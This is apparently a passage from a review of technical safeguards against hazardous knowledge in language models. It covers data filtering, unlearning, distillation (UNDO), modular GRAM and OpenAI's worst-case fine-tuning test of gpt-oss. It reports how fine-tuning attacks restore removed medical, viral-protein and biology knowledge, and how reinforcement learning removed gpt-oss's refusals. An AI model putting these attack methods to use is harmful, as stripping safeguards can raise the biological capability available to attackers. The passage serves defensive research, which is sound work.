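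The advantage over unlearning under attack depended on the kind of filter. Restoring the 1.8-billion-weight model's performance on medical text took 13 times as much data after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Token filtering also made refusal training easier, and token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model while still answering ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

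*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a second measure to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which pushes the model away from medicine throughout pretraining. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights. The first row gives the amount of medical text an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text.

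| | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed by the attacker | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |
| Rise in loss on general text | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Rise in loss on biology questions | 0.44 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.59 |

With suppression, the attack took 20 times longer than with filtering alone, and suppression harmed the model's biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

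These totals are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, partly because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting the text of medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which probably takes much less data than learning enough facts to answer expert questions. The document filter also left some medical content in the training data.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that process protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in GPU time for the largest model.

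The studies disagree about how protection changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

### Distillation into a fresh model

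Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's predictions. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it lacks a skill really lacks it.

One experiment used two small models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. The bilingual model was fine-tuned until its predictions almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. When both were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to make the same predictions, was about as slow as the English-only model. All three had behaved almost identically before the training on Korean, so testing their answers could not have revealed which one still had Korean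 in its weights.

Unlearning can therefore supply the behaviour, and a fresh student can copy it without inheriting the hidden knowledge. This worked with three unlearning methods, though less well when unlearning had damaged the teacher's other skills. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

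θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

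Those results come from small models and cleanly separated skills, such as Korean and English or multiplication and addition. Lee and colleagues also used UNDO to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning in every test, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

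Distillation can also pass on refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate a teacher that had seen refusals and explanations of harm throughout pretraining. Later fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the success rate of attacks on the student by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety training. The student starts from its original weights, so although the method makes refusals last longer, it gives no reason to think that hazardous knowledge has been removed.

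### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

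The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They trained one version of the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a computer terminal.

The biology version improved substantially. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the 20% expert baseline. It remained below the 54% expert baseline for finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, on one internal biology test and lower on the others. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to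 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Fine-tuning did little to improve performance in cybersecurity. After the model trained on 264 hacking-competition challenges, its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The results therefore contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models. They had not fine-tuned the competing open models, so they probably overstated the increase. The comparison also covers only the models of 2025.

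Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, which supplies knowledge from outside the weights. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous text from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving had no clear effect, since o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without the halving, did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues never trained gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, so an attacker who did so might produce a more capable model than their "worst case".

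### Filtering compared with removal after training

A developer has to decide what to filter before pretraining. If it recognises a danger later, or finds that the filter missed something, it has to pretrain again or use unlearning. In Deep Ignorance, one training run for a model that is small by current standards took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. Unlearning takes far less compute, and a developer can repeat it whenever the list of dangerous subjects changes.

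*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more flexible alternative called GRAM. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can delete a module before releasing the weights, or keep it for trusted users.

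| | Filtering | Unlearning | Unlearning and distillation | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must choose the subjects | Before pretraining | Any time | Any time | Before pretraining |
| Data to label | All of it | A small sample | A small sample | Ideally all of it |
| Main computing cost | A pretraining run for each version | A short training run | 60% to 80% of a pretraining run in small tests | One pretraining run for all versions |
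| Restoring the subject for trusted users | Train again or supply documents | Keep the original model | Keep the original model | Switch the module on |

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM and filtering on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM closely matched filtering with one training run instead of five. Both methods resisted fine-tuning better in larger models, but the attacker always had about half a million tokens, a smaller share of a larger model's training data.

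Precision depends on the labels as well as the method. When half the labels were missing, the filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model was only as good as one that had completed 60%, probably because unlabelled text on a subject still mainly changed that subject's module.
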